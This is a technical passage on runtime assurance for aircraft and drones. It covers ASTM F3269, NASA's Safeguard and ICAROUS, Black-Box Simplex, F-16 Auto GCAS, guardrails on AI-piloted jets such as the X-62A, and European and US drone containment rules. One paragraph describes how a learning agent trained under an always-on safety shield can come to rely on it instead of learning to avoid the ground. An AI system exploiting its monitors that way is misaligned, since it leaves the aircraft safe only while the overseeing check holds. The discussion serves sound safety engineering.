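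The formula can also overstate coverage when a system guards against several hazards. For example, the only working monitor at a point might detect altitude violations, while the only working recovery function there prevents the drone from crossing the fence sideways. The point belongs to both unions, so the formula might count it as covered, although the system could not handle either hazard there. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a stricter condition: the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery function. A careful designer would calculate coverage for each hazard separately and count only the points covered for every hazard.

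The formula also leaves out time. The drone keeps moving between detection and recovery, so the recovery function has to work from where the drone will be when recovery begins. That point has to lie in what Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set, from which the drone can still avoid the fence.

### False alarms, rapid switching and poor design

A wide recovery region makes a crossing less likely, but it also triggers unnecessary recoveries. The standard recommends setting the threshold so that the rate of these false alarms is acceptable, and stating that rate in the specification. The 2017 edition explained that false alarms reduce users' confidence. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the recovery function, since braking wastes a few seconds but cutting power wrecks the drone.

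Suppose a drone flies parallel to the threshold and 3 metres inside it, with independent, normally distributed position errors that have a standard deviation of 1 metre. About 0.13 per cent of the readings will place the drone beyond the threshold. At five readings per second, this causes a false alarm about every two and a half minutes. If the monitor waits for three such readings in a row, false alarms happen about once in two and a half years of flying. But waiting adds 0.4 seconds to the delay, and a drone flying towards the fence at 8 metres per second travels 3.2 metres in that time. Real GPS errors change slowly, so consecutive readings tend to be wrong together and waiting helps less than this calculation suggests.

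Another problem is rapid switching between the complex function and the recovery function, which engineers call chattering. If both handovers happen 20 metres from the fence, the recovery function may push the drone back to 20.1 metres, and the autopilot will immediately fly it forward again. ASTM advises designers to prevent this but does not prescribe a method. A common remedy is to have the recovery function take over at 20 metres and give control back only at 30. The designer must also prevent harmful jolts during each handover.

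Using two distances would slow the cycle but not end it, because an autopilot that keeps trying to complete its route would return each time, as the octocopter did in Safeguard's tests. The 2017 edition suggested treating repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign of a faulty complex function. ASTM removed this suggestion in 2021, but it was worth keeping because a monitor could easily count recoveries and land the drone after the third.

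The 2021 edition advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function, much as Hobbs and colleagues do. Nagarajan and colleagues mention earlier research on giving partial credit for assurance work the manufacturer has done on the complex function. Such credit would give manufacturers some reason to do that work even if it falls short of full certification.

All of this advice concerns the system's logic. F3269 leaves designers to consider the integration of hardware and software separately. This omission is significant because some of the faults in NASA's projects, such as the poor placement of Safeguard's GPS antennas, arose during integration.

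### Where Safeguard and ICAROUS fit

Neither NASA system is a textbook example of F3269, but most of their parts have a counterpart in it.

| F3269 | Safeguard | ICAROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The autopilot | The mission software |
| Input manager | Comparison of two position sources | Little of its own, since position usually comes from the autopilot |
| Safety monitor | Boundary check and fall calculation | Geofence, traffic and flight-plan monitors |
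| Arbitrator | Not needed | Decision maker |
| Switch | Relay and cable cutter | Decision maker |
| Recovery function | Power cut | Avoidance manoeuvres |

Safeguard's warning line does not fit F3269 well. It signals the autopilot to turn away, but the autopilot is the complex function, and F3269 requires an assured recovery function. The warning is useful, but it gets no safety credit under the standard.

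The power cut also fits the standard poorly. The standard requires the monitor to support a return from the recovery function to the complex function, but Safeguard cannot reconnect a cable it has cut. Elsewhere, the standard acknowledges that a return may be neither possible nor desirable. The 2017 edition was clearer because it recognised "terminal" recovery functions, which keep control until the end of the flight. ASTM probably did not mean to exclude flight termination in 2021, since DLR's example uses it.

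ICAROUS has a more serious problem because its recovery function depends on the ordinary autopilot. The 2017 edition dealt with this by separating out a "vehicle management system", the equipment that carries out every recovery, which might include a certified autopilot. ICAROUS would fit this scheme if its autopilot were assured and only the mission software were not, but the drones in NASA's tests used ordinary autopilots. ICAROUS would also need an input manager to check the autopilot's position data.

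The reference governor that Balachandran and colleagues tested reduces the pilot's commanded speed near a fence, whereas F3269 describes a switch between separate sources of commands. A designer could treat the governor as a recovery function that takes the pilot's command as an input. The command would then have to pass through the input manager, because recovery functions accept only assured data.

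F3269 also allows several runtime assurance systems on the same aircraft, as long as they do not compete to produce the same output. ICAROUS and Safeguard meet this condition if ICAROUS steers and Safeguard controls the motor power. They did not meet it in NASA's Langley flights, where both acted through the autopilot.

### The difficulty of building a trusted recovery function

Runtime assurance depends on a recovery function that works whenever the monitor needs it. The standard requires the function's output to be available at the moment of selection and to keep the aircraft within the predefined bounds. However, it only recommends that the function inform the monitor when it cannot provide an output. This item appears in the list of requirements but uses "should", ASTM's term for recommendations, instead of "shall", its term for requirements. A separate rule does require the designer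 to ensure that failures of the assured parts are detected and handled.

A simple recovery function is enough for a multicopter over an empty field. A drone over a city may have to plan a route around buildings, aircraft and people, and a program that does this well may be nearly as hard to verify as the autopilot it replaces. The 2017 edition of F3269 advised designers to keep recovery commands as simple as practicable, but ASTM removed that advice in 2021.

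A human is a possible alternative, since F3269 allows a person to act as a recovery function. But the standard's ground-collision example treats even a licensed pilot as unassured, because a licence does not rule out disorientation or incapacity. It is hard to see how a person could then count as assured in the recovery role.

Usama Mehmood, Stanley Bak and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2022, which they called the Black-Box Simplex architecture. In the original Simplex design, engineers verify the backup controller before use. In the black-box version, nobody has to verify either controller, because a trusted checker tests each plan during operation. The cycle has four steps:

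1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands to follow it, ending in a state where the aircraft can safely remain, such as a hover inside the fence.
3. The checker predicts the result of the whole plan. If every state is safe, it stores the backup sequence and lets the main controller's command through.
4. If the plan fails the check, the aircraft follows the last backup sequence that passed.

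For example, a drone might be 18.8 metres from a fence and flying towards it at 8 metres per second. The main controller proposes continuing for another 0.2 seconds, which would bring the drone to 17.2 metres. The backup plan is to brake from there, which takes 16 metres and would stop the drone 1.2 metres from the fence, so the checker accepts and stores the plan. At 17.2 metres, the main controller again proposes continuing, but braking from 15.6 metres would take the drone over the fence. The checker rejects the new plan, and the drone brakes using the stored one.

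If a bug makes the backup controller propose an absurd plan, the checker rejects that too, and the drone again uses its stored plan. As long as the drone starts with a safe plan and the predictions are right, it stays safe at every step, even if a poor backup controller often interrupts the mission. This lets engineers use powerful planners and neural networks as backups. In the researchers' simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

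The approach moves the difficulty from the backup controller to the checker, which has to predict the aircraft's motion accurately and quickly enough for every cycle. A stored list of commands also cannot respond to a gust unless the checker has allowed for wind.

Black-Box Simplex could still satisfy F3269 if the designer treats the backup controller as another complex function, and the checker and stored plan as the assured parts. A stored plan is always ready, which suits the requirement that the recovery output be available when the monitor selects it. ICAROUS's original design similarly put a verified check after an unverified optimiser.

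### Learned components and the regulators' position

The 2021 edition was written with machine learning in mind. One of its examples, by Mike Vukas of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the runtime assurance system takes over, and the pilot can disconnect everything and fly by hand. Another example, by Suresh Kannan, is based on two decades of experimental flights with a neural network that learns the difference between the aircraft and its mathematical model. It also has a human safety pilot as the last resort.

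The 2021 edition was also meant to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But a new network may fly the aircraft closer to the limits than the old one did and cause more false alarms or rapid switching. The manufacturer would need to repeat the tests for both after each upgrade, even if the bounds and the monitor stayed the same.

Regulation has lagged behind the standard. The FAA's *Q4 2025 Small Airplane Issues List* (2025) describes adaptive autopilots as non-deterministic and new to small aeroplanes. In December 2025 the FAA was still drafting policy on them, and manufacturers had to discuss each proposal with the agency.

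The FAA has not adopted F3269 as a standard way to certify small aeroplanes. The main table in the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), in effect since 18 November 2026, lists no standard between F3254 and F3309. This does not amount to a rejection, because the list is for traditional aeroplanes and a manufacturer with a novel design can propose another method for the FAA to accept.

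The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a table of methods it recognises for checking drone designs. Its *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS* does not mention F3269 and names a draft European standard, prEN 4709-006, for enhanced containment. Manufacturers propose their own methods, and EASA has to agree to them. In both Europe and the United States, a company that wants to rely on F3269 therefore has to justify using it in its own project.

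## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16, and runtime assurance for AI pilots

In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out over the Arizona desert while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g, almost nine times normal body weight. The jet went into a dive and dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student to recover as the jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. A recorded voice in the cockpit also gave warnings. At about the time of the third call, software took over the controls, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

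Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) over nearly three decades. It entered service in late 2014 and runs on more than 600 F-16s, which makes it the main example of runtime assurance in military use. The first worked example in ASTM F3269 is a ground collision system of this kind, with the pilot as the complex function.

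The hazard is controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### Finding the last safe moment

Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it began to recover. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, using the jet's position from its navigation system. Let $(x(t), y(t), z(t))$ be the predicted path and $T$ the height of the ground on the map. The system takes over when

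$$\min_{t \ge 0}\,\bigl[z(t) - T(x(t), y(t))\bigr] \le 0$$

The system acts when the predicted path first touches the ground, though in practice it adds a margin to the terrain. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests aircraft, the jet rolls abruptly upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain. The pilot then gets control back.

The height a jet needs depends on its speed and on how steeply it is diving. Suppose it flies at a constant speed $v$, dives at an angle $\gamma$ below the horizon and pulls $n$ g with its wings level. The nose comes up at a rate of $g(n - \cos\gamma)/v$ while the jet descends at $v \sin\gamma$. Dividing the second by the first and integrating gives the height lost:

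$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}\right)$$

At 550 knots and 5 g, the results are as follows.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull | Extra height lost for each second spent rolling upright |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 900 ft | 460 ft |
| 45° | 1,900 ft | 660 ft |
| 60° | 3,200 ft | 800 ft |
| 90° | 6,000 ft | 930 ft |

A real jet needs somewhat more altitude to pull out than the formula gives, because the g-force takes time to build up. For a 7 g pull from a 45-degree dive at 550 knots, the formula gives 1,300 feet. A chart in an accident report by the U.S. Air Force (2021) gives about 2,000 feet.

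A fixed minimum height would not work well for a fighter, because one high enough to stop a vertical dive in time would also interrupt low-level flights. Auto GCAS, like Safeguard, instead recalculates its trigger threshold from the aircraft's current motion.

### Why saving the aircraft comes third

The developers' requirements, in order of priority, were that the system do no harm, not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Air Combat Command, which operates much of the Air Force's fighter fleet, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

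It makes sense to put the system's purpose last. Almost every flight would end safely without Auto GCAS, so even a rare fault that caused crashes could destroy more aircraft than the system saves. Pilots would also have a reason to turn off a system that spoiled their attack runs.

The order also affects what should happen when the position data is doubtful. Safeguard ends the flight, which is acceptable over an empty field. A fighter has a pilot on board who is probably flying it well, so doing no harm means not intervening. The drawback is that the system may be unavailable when the pilot needs it.

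Auto GCAS avoids interfering with pilots by acting so late that a pilot who recovers earlier never notices it. In a 45-degree dive at 550 knots, its 5 g pull loses 1,900 feet of altitude, while a 7 g pull loses 1,300. An alert pilot planning to pull 7 g could wait until the jet was about 600 feet lower, which is a little under a second later. Only a pilot who meant to use that time would find the activation a nuisance, and few have a reason to.

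Pilots can override Auto GCAS. Edwards Air Force Base reports that one squadron briefs its pilots on what the system does and has a checklist item to confirm that it is on. O'Sullivan, a pilot there who had just seen it work firsthand, said that "it does what it's supposed to and it works", but his opinion is weak evidence of what pilots in general think. Demand from other air forces is a better sign that users want the system. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

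### How many aircraft it has saved

*Auto GCAS*, a web page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with 12 saves involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, presumably because one jet had two people on board. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary said the totals were at least that high. An earlier count from the Air Force Research Laboratory was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020.

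Twelve saves in about twelve years is a good record for a system that should almost never act, but it is not a success rate. Calculating one would also require the number of times the system failed to act when it should have and the number of times it acted unnecessarily.

Deciding whether an event counts as a save also takes some judgement. The F-22, another fighter, has a similar system, and the EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits it with three saves while Lockheed Martin credits it with one. The disagreement appears to come from differences in the available data and between versions of the software. In one of these events, the software took control 4,520 feet above the water, with the nose 42 degrees down and the jet flying at 800 miles per hour. The jet lost about 2,800 feet, coming within 1,730 feet of the surface. The formula gives a loss of 2,700 feet for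 a 5 g pull, which is close, although the F-22's recovery may differ from the F-16's.

The pilots often helped with the recovery. Popular Science describes two saves over a Nevada test range in 2020, in which the software engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots had blacked out, woke during the pull-up and helped with it. The student in Arizona also added g as he regained consciousness. These events show that the system starts the recovery in time, but they are weaker evidence that its 5 g pull would have been enough without the pilots' help.

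However, the pilots probably would not have woken in time without it. According to a U.S. Air Force report on a fatal crash in April 2018, a pilot with the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, blacked out and stopped making deliberate control inputs about 3,500 feet above the ground, with the jet 68 degrees nose down. He began pulling up five seconds later, at 406 feet, and hit the ground a second after that. At that dive angle, he could not have recovered safely below 2,300 feet, which the jet reached about two seconds after he blacked out. Any automatic system would have had to act within those two seconds. According to the report, unconsciousness from high g lasts 2 to 38 seconds, followed by up to 97 seconds of confusion.

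### Losses it did not prevent

Some F-16s have crashed because they did not have Auto GCAS. An F-16C hit a forest in Michigan on the night of 8 December 2020, killing its pilot. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the jet did not have the system, although some other F-16Cs did.

The jet did have an older warning function, which alerts the pilot when the jet's height drops to what it would lose in a 4 g pull-up, plus a buffer. It measured height with a radar on the jet's belly. The jet was banked and diving so steeply that the radar could not track the ground, so the pilot would have received no alert. Auto GCAS instead looks up the terrain height on a stored map, which works at any angle as long as it has an accurate position.

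That condition might not have held in Michigan. The jet's GPS was not tracking any satellites, and the pilot had turned off the inertial navigation system to realign it. This removed some flight information from the displays shortly before the jet entered cloud. Such a navigation fault can disorient the pilot and deprive Auto GCAS of position data at the same time. Auto GCAS would have given the pilot a better chance, but it is not clear that it would have prevented the crash.

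The same combination could arise elsewhere. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the loss of a jet near Kunsan, South Korea, in December 2023 to the failure of its combined GPS and inertial unit in bad weather, which left the pilot without primary flight instruments. Safeguard's designers dealt with shared faults by giving the monitor its own sensors. On a fighter, a backup position source independent of the pilot's displays would serve the same purpose.

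Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in early January 2026, while its fleet was still waiting for Auto GCAS. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan's military then wrote to the US Air Force chief of staff to ask for the work to be sped up. The United States released new flight control software for testing in July. The long wait shows that adding runtime assurance to an existing aircraft can be slow even when the design is proven, because the monitor must be able to take over the flight controls.

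### Extending the system to other aircraft

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and Lockheed Martin expects more than 3,200 aircraft to carry it eventually. The programme office estimates that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. The Navy's version, the F-35C, was tested separately at Patuxent River in Maryland.

As a next step, Lockheed Martin and the government have developed an automatic air collision avoidance system and combined it with Auto GCAS. They project that the two together will save 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years. The combined system is harder to design than Auto GCAS alone because other aircraft move and do not appear on any map. The two monitors can also call for conflicting maneuvers, for example if pulling up to avoid a hill would bring the jet into the path of its wingman. F3269 would require an arbitrator to choose between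 them.

Captions in the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describe the F-16 system as "actively being expanded and upgraded".

### When the pilot is a learned agent

In principle, a neural network could replace the pilot under Auto GCAS. F3269's example already allows a pilot, an operator on the ground or an autonomous guidance system to control the aircraft.

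This idea has gone furthest on the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School. In 2023, machine-learning agents flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights.

Human pilots tried and failed to break the geofence, altitude and g-force limits of the aircraft's Guardrails system. This was a good test because they were looking for weaknesses, but an agent may behave in ways no pilot would think of trying, such as reversing the controls many times a second. The number of times the limits trigger per flight hour also matters, because an agent that triggers them every few minutes depends on them as heavily as a failing autopilot depends on its geofence.

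Training can cause this dependence. Hobbs and colleagues note that some researchers keep a runtime assurance mechanism, called a shield, switched on while an agent learns by trial and error. The shield prevents crashes, but if it always pulls the aircraft up and the agent is not penalised, the agent has no reason to learn to avoid the ground. Developers can reduce this problem by penalising each intervention and testing the agent in simulation with the shield off.

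When people are on board, limits on g-force also have to protect the safety pilot, who can black out. The Thunderbirds pilot had pulled 7.9 g less than a minute before his accident without passing out. He then pushed to minus 2 g and pulled to 8.6 g within about five seconds. The F-16's limit is about 9 g, so a guardrail set to protect the airframe would have allowed this manoeuvre. A learned agent could fly the same sequence and leave nobody able to take over. The limit therefore has to account for the order and speed of changes in g as well as the peak.

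Tests have since moved to more aircraft. By July 2026, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had begun flying F-16s with a kit that lets AI agents control them, under a project called VENOM. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that both piloted flights and autonomy tests had started. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the human as "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises the agent and can step in. In Auto GCAS, software steps in for the person instead. The Arizona dive lost about 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, so a supervisor would have little time to notice a mistake near the ground, and automatic recovery is still necessary.

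Collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, will not have a pilot who can wake up during a recovery. The automatic recovery has to work without a pilot's help, though it could pull harder than 5 g if the airframe allowed, since nobody on board could black out.

### Why the ground is an easy case

Auto GCAS works partly because the ground is an unusually easy hazard to avoid. It does not move, so engineers can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up, is right almost every time. An unnecessary recovery delays the pilot by only a few seconds. These conditions allow a simple monitor and a simple recovery function.

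The Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin are also working on a case without most of these advantages. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes Have Remy, a project that would use AI to help fighters evade surface-to-air missiles, and compares it with Auto GCAS. Unlike the ground, a missile moves, and the best way to escape depends on where it is and how it responds. In a dogfight on the X-62A, the learned agent is the complex function and assured software can overrule it, whereas in missile avoidance the AI would supply the recovery itself, and F3269 requires a recovery function to be assured. The developers would therefore need either to show that the AI's manoeuvres are reliable or to put a trusted check after the AI, as Black-Box Simplex does.

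## Containment rules for civil drones in Europe and the United States

NASA's rotorcraft studies concluded that a cheap drone over an empty field needs a very good containment system, but did not quantify that requirement. European regulators now set numerical requirements, which depend largely on how many people live next to the field and are far less strict than those for airliners. The US rules for small drones rely instead on a pilot who can see the aircraft.

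Europe's figures come from SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), a method for flights that are too risky for the basic drone rules but do not need full certification. JARUS, the international drone-rulemaking group, wrote it, and EASA published the current version, 2.5, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The operator works through ten steps and submits the result to the national aviation authority, which decides whether to authorise the flights. The target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground.

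### The areas around a flight

SORA divides the space around a drone into nested areas. The table gives their sizes for a 2.5-metre multicopter with a top speed of 30 metres per second, flying at 10 metres per second and up to 100 metres high.

| Area | What happens there | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal flight | The operator chooses |
| Contingency volume | The pilot or the software brings the drone back or lands it | 22 m wide |
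| Ground risk buffer | The drone comes down after its flight has been cut short | 114 m wide, or 49 m using a fall calculation |
| Adjacent ground area | Nobody plans to fly here, but a fly-away could reach it | Up to 5.4 km from the contingency volume |

The first two areas together form the operational volume. If the drone leaves it, the operator must end the flight immediately. The edge of the operational volume corresponds to Safeguard's terminate boundary, and the outer edge of the buffer corresponds to its hard boundary, except that neither edge moves during the flight.

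The width of the contingency volume comes from a sample formula in EASA's guidance. For a multicopter with speed $v$, reaction time $t_R$ and maximum tilt $\theta$, it is

$$S = 7 + v\,t_R + \frac{v^2}{2g\tan\theta}$$

The 7 metres cover errors in satellite position, position holding and the map. A one-second pilot reaction adds 10 metres and stopping at a 45-degree tilt adds 5.1, for a total width of about 22 metres. The guidance accepts a shorter reaction time for an automatic system such as a geofence, and a reaction of 0.2 seconds would cut the width to about 14 metres.

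The simplest rule sets the buffer's width to the height of the operational volume plus half the drone's width. The alternative for multicopters is the fall formula that Safeguard's designers started from. Both drones that lost power in NASA's tests travelled farther than the formula predicts, so the 49-metre figure seems too low for a windy day.

For fixed-wing aircraft, the width of the buffer depends mostly on how the operator ends the flight. EASA gives the example of an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second that glides 20 metres for every metre it drops. The buffer has to be 2,990 metres wide if the operator only switches off the engine, but 151 metres is enough if the control surfaces also lock in a position that prevents gliding.

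### What the three levels require

SORA has three levels of containment: low, medium and high. Each level combines integrity (how well the system works) with assurance (how good the evidence for it is). The weaker of the two sets the level, so an excellent geofence supported only by the manufacturer's claims counts as low.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | No probable single failure can cause it, or it happens less than once in 1,000 flight hours | Same as low | No remote single failure can cause it, or it happens less than once in 10,000 flight hours |
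| Leaving the ground risk buffer | No design requirement | No single failure can cause it | Same as medium |
| Software and electronics | No specific standard | A recognised development standard, if a mistake could take the drone directly beyond the buffer | Same as medium |
| Evidence | Designer and operator declare compliance after some analysis and tests | Tests, analysis, simulation or inspection | EASA verifies the design, and the national authority checks the rest |

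A "probable" failure is one that engineers expect at least once in the item's life. A "remote" failure is unlikely on any particular drone but may happen several times across all drones of that type. The rule also covers failures of outside systems the drone depends on, such as satellite navigation.

Medium containment adds a second barrier to the requirements for low containment, but the limit on how often the drone may leave its volume stays the same. EASA's first example of such a barrier is an independent flight termination system. Safeguard is a device of this kind, although the GPS-only version that NASA flew might not pass, because the rule also counts failures of outside systems such as GPS.

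EASA defines a failure as something that stops a part from working as intended. It calls a programming mistake an "error", which may cause a failure but isn't one. The low containment requirements therefore don't specifically cover how the software is written. At the higher levels, the software standard applies to software whose errors could take the drone directly past the buffer. If an independent device can always cut the power, the standard presumably applies to that device and not to the autopilot. ASTM F3269 makes the same division. A manufacturer could offer F3269 as part of its evidence, but the authority would have to accept it.

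The failure rates are hard to prove by flying. Even if the drone never leaves its permitted volume, a designer needs about 3,000 flight hours to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one exit in 1,000 hours, and 30,000 hours to show that it is below one in 10,000. Since 30,000 hours is more than three years of continuous flight, most designers will probably rely on analysing the effects of single failures instead.

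### A field beside a town

Suppose an operator sprays crops with the 2.5-metre multicopter, which weighs 40 kg. The farmland has fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and few other aircraft fly there. A neighbouring town raises the average density of the adjacent area to 3,000 people per square kilometre.

EASA's tables first give the farmland a ground risk class of 4 on a scale from 1 to 10. This and the light air traffic lead to a SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level) of III, on a scale from I to VI that expresses how much confidence the authority needs that the operation will stay under control. A third table gives the containment level. A drone under 25 kg could get credit for people being under roofs, but a 40 kg drone cannot without evidence that it would not go through them.

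The operator might instead keep everyone uninvolved out of the field and the buffer. This is how the requirements compare:

| | Ordinary farmland | Cleared field |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 4 | 1 |
| SAIL | III | II |
| Containment on a normal day | Low | Medium |
| Containment with 60,000 people at an open-air event within 1 km | Medium | High |

Clearing the field lowers the SAIL, which makes the containment rule stricter but reduces the demands on the drone itself. At SAIL III, the authority asks for evidence that the designer considered system safety and reliability, which it does not normally do at SAIL II. A less reliable drone will lose control more often, and the town is as close as before, so the drone needs stronger containment. NASA's researchers proposed the same trade for their crop sprayer.

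SORA assumes that a crashing drone of this size endangers 65 square metres and that most impacts kill. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, that is roughly 0.2 deaths per crash. If the drone left its volume once in 1,000 hours and always came down in the adjacent area, it would cause about 200 deaths per million flight hours, 200 times the target of one. The emergency procedure therefore has to stop about 199 of every 200 escapes before the drone reaches the town. On ordinary farmland, at the low containment level, that procedure can be a pilot pressing a button, and nobody outside the project has to check it.

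Using an average density is also questionable. If a dense district of 20,000 people lay just beyond the buffer and the rest of the adjacent area were empty, the average would be only about 220 people per square kilometre, which is in the lowest band. EASA uses the average because it assumes that a drone flies away in a random direction for a random time. This is reasonable for a drone that flies on until its battery dies, but less so for one that fails while crossing the edge next to the district.

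ILT, the Dutch transport inspectorate, thought the "enhanced" containment rule in earlier versions applied to operations whose actual risk did not justify it, according to a document in the register of Transpordiamet, Estonia's transport authority. Version 2.5 replaced the choice between basic and enhanced containment with the three levels.

### Part 107 and the unfinished Part 108

Part 107, the US rule for small drones, has no equivalent to these levels. It dates from 2016 and, according to AIN (2026), originally allowed flights only in daylight. A 2021 amendment made some flights over people possible, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The rule still requires the drone to be kept in sight, and most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly beyond that range, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

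Containment under Part 107 therefore depends mainly on a person watching the aircraft. That works for a small job close by, but EASA's guidance estimates that a pilot can make out the position and orientation of a one-metre multicopter only up to about 350 metres away. Judging from that distance whether it has crossed an invisible line is harder still.

In the United States, too, the FAA "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers," its spokesperson Ian Gregor said in The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*.

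Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would fly at or below 400 feet from designated sites with controlled access, and operators would need FAA approval for the area of flight. These requirements do not by themselves specify what on the aircraft must enforce the boundary of that area, or how reliably, whereas SORA sets numerical requirements for reliability.

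The final text of Part 108 is not public. The FAA sent it to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had already missed an earlier deadline of 1 February 2026, set by a presidential order. American manufacturers therefore cannot yet know what the rule will require them to build.

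The proposal's most contested provision, according to DroneXL (2026), concerns right of way rather than containment. It would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

### DJI turns its fence into a warning

For more than a decade, the strictest boundaries that many American pilots met were set by a private company, the Chinese firm DJI, which is the world's largest drone maker. DJI introduced its geofencing in 2013, when there were few formal drone rules. The default no-fly zones covered places such as airports, prisons and power plants. A 2015 update added temporary restrictions, for example above forest fires. It also let users "self-authorize" a flight in some restricted areas if they had a legitimate reason (Fortune, 2015).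 DJI kept staff on duty around the clock to process unlocking requests.

DJI began removing its geo-fencing in January 2024 in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. In the United States, DJI's no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones" on 13 January 2025. The app now shows official FAA data in place of DJI's own and alerts the pilot, but Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* confirms that it no longer stops the flight. In EASA's glossary terms, DJI replaced geo-fencing with geo-awareness, which leaves the response to the pilot.

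DJI (2025) gave two main reasons for the change. Aviation authorities had published their own maps and rules, and Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and position, had made offenders easier to find. The change also returned control to operators, in line with the principle of "the operator bearing final responsibility". Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said in an interview reported by TechSpot that geofencing had filled a regulatory gap but was never foolproof, and that regulators had chosen training, airspace permissions and Remote ID instead. DJI denied that politics played a part, although it faced a possible US ban at the time. It also maintains that saving money was not a primary consideration, according to DroneXL (2025).

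Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, disagreed publicly. In Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, he refers to "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace.

Schulman's argument is the stronger one on careless pilots. The fence stopped the flight, whereas Remote ID helps the police find the pilot afterwards, and the chance of being caught will not deter someone who doesn't know that a zone exists. C-UAS Hub also notes that drones under 0.55 lb are exempt from Remote ID. DJI's argument is stronger on determined offenders, since they could always fly another make of drone.

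In the best-known incident, a DJI drone reportedly hit a firefighting aircraft less than a week before the US change, while the old system was still in place. The incident therefore can't show whether the change led to more incursions. If anything, it supports Welsh's remark that the fence was never foolproof. A better test would use the staggered dates in Europe to check whether incursions by DJI drones rose in Belgium, Germany and France in early 2024, compared with countries that still had the fence.

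### Who draws the line, and who answers for crossing it

| | Who decides the boundary | Who may override it | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | The operator proposes it, the national authority approves it | Nobody during the flight; a new area needs the authority's agreement | The operator |
| Part 107 | The FAA | The FAA, through waivers and airspace permissions | The pilot or operator |
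| DJI's old fence | DJI | DJI's staff, or in some zones the user | The pilot or operator |
| DJI's warnings | The FAA, in the United States | The pilot, by ignoring the warning | The pilot or operator |

DJI's old geofence was unusual because the company set the boundaries but was not responsible for flights that crossed them. Pilots with every legal permission had to ask DJI to unlock the drone if its map was too cautious, and they were still to blame if the map left out a restricted area. Under the new arrangement, a public authority controls the map, but the drone no longer enforces it.

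SORA divides the work among more parties. The designer supplies the evidence about the aircraft, the authority should choose the population maps, and EASA verifies the design when high containment is required. The operator is responsible for flying safely and within the authorisation, and is fully responsible for keeping people out of a cleared field. Some operators may also approve their own flight areas under a general authorisation, so nobody outside the company has to check a particular area before take-off.

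SORA does not cover drones that carry weapons, munitions or explosives. EASA adds that dangerous cargo might need its own safety case, for example one showing that the drone can contain the cargo as well as itself.

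## Onboard limits on weapon release: arming safeties, Golden Horde and Arkin's governor

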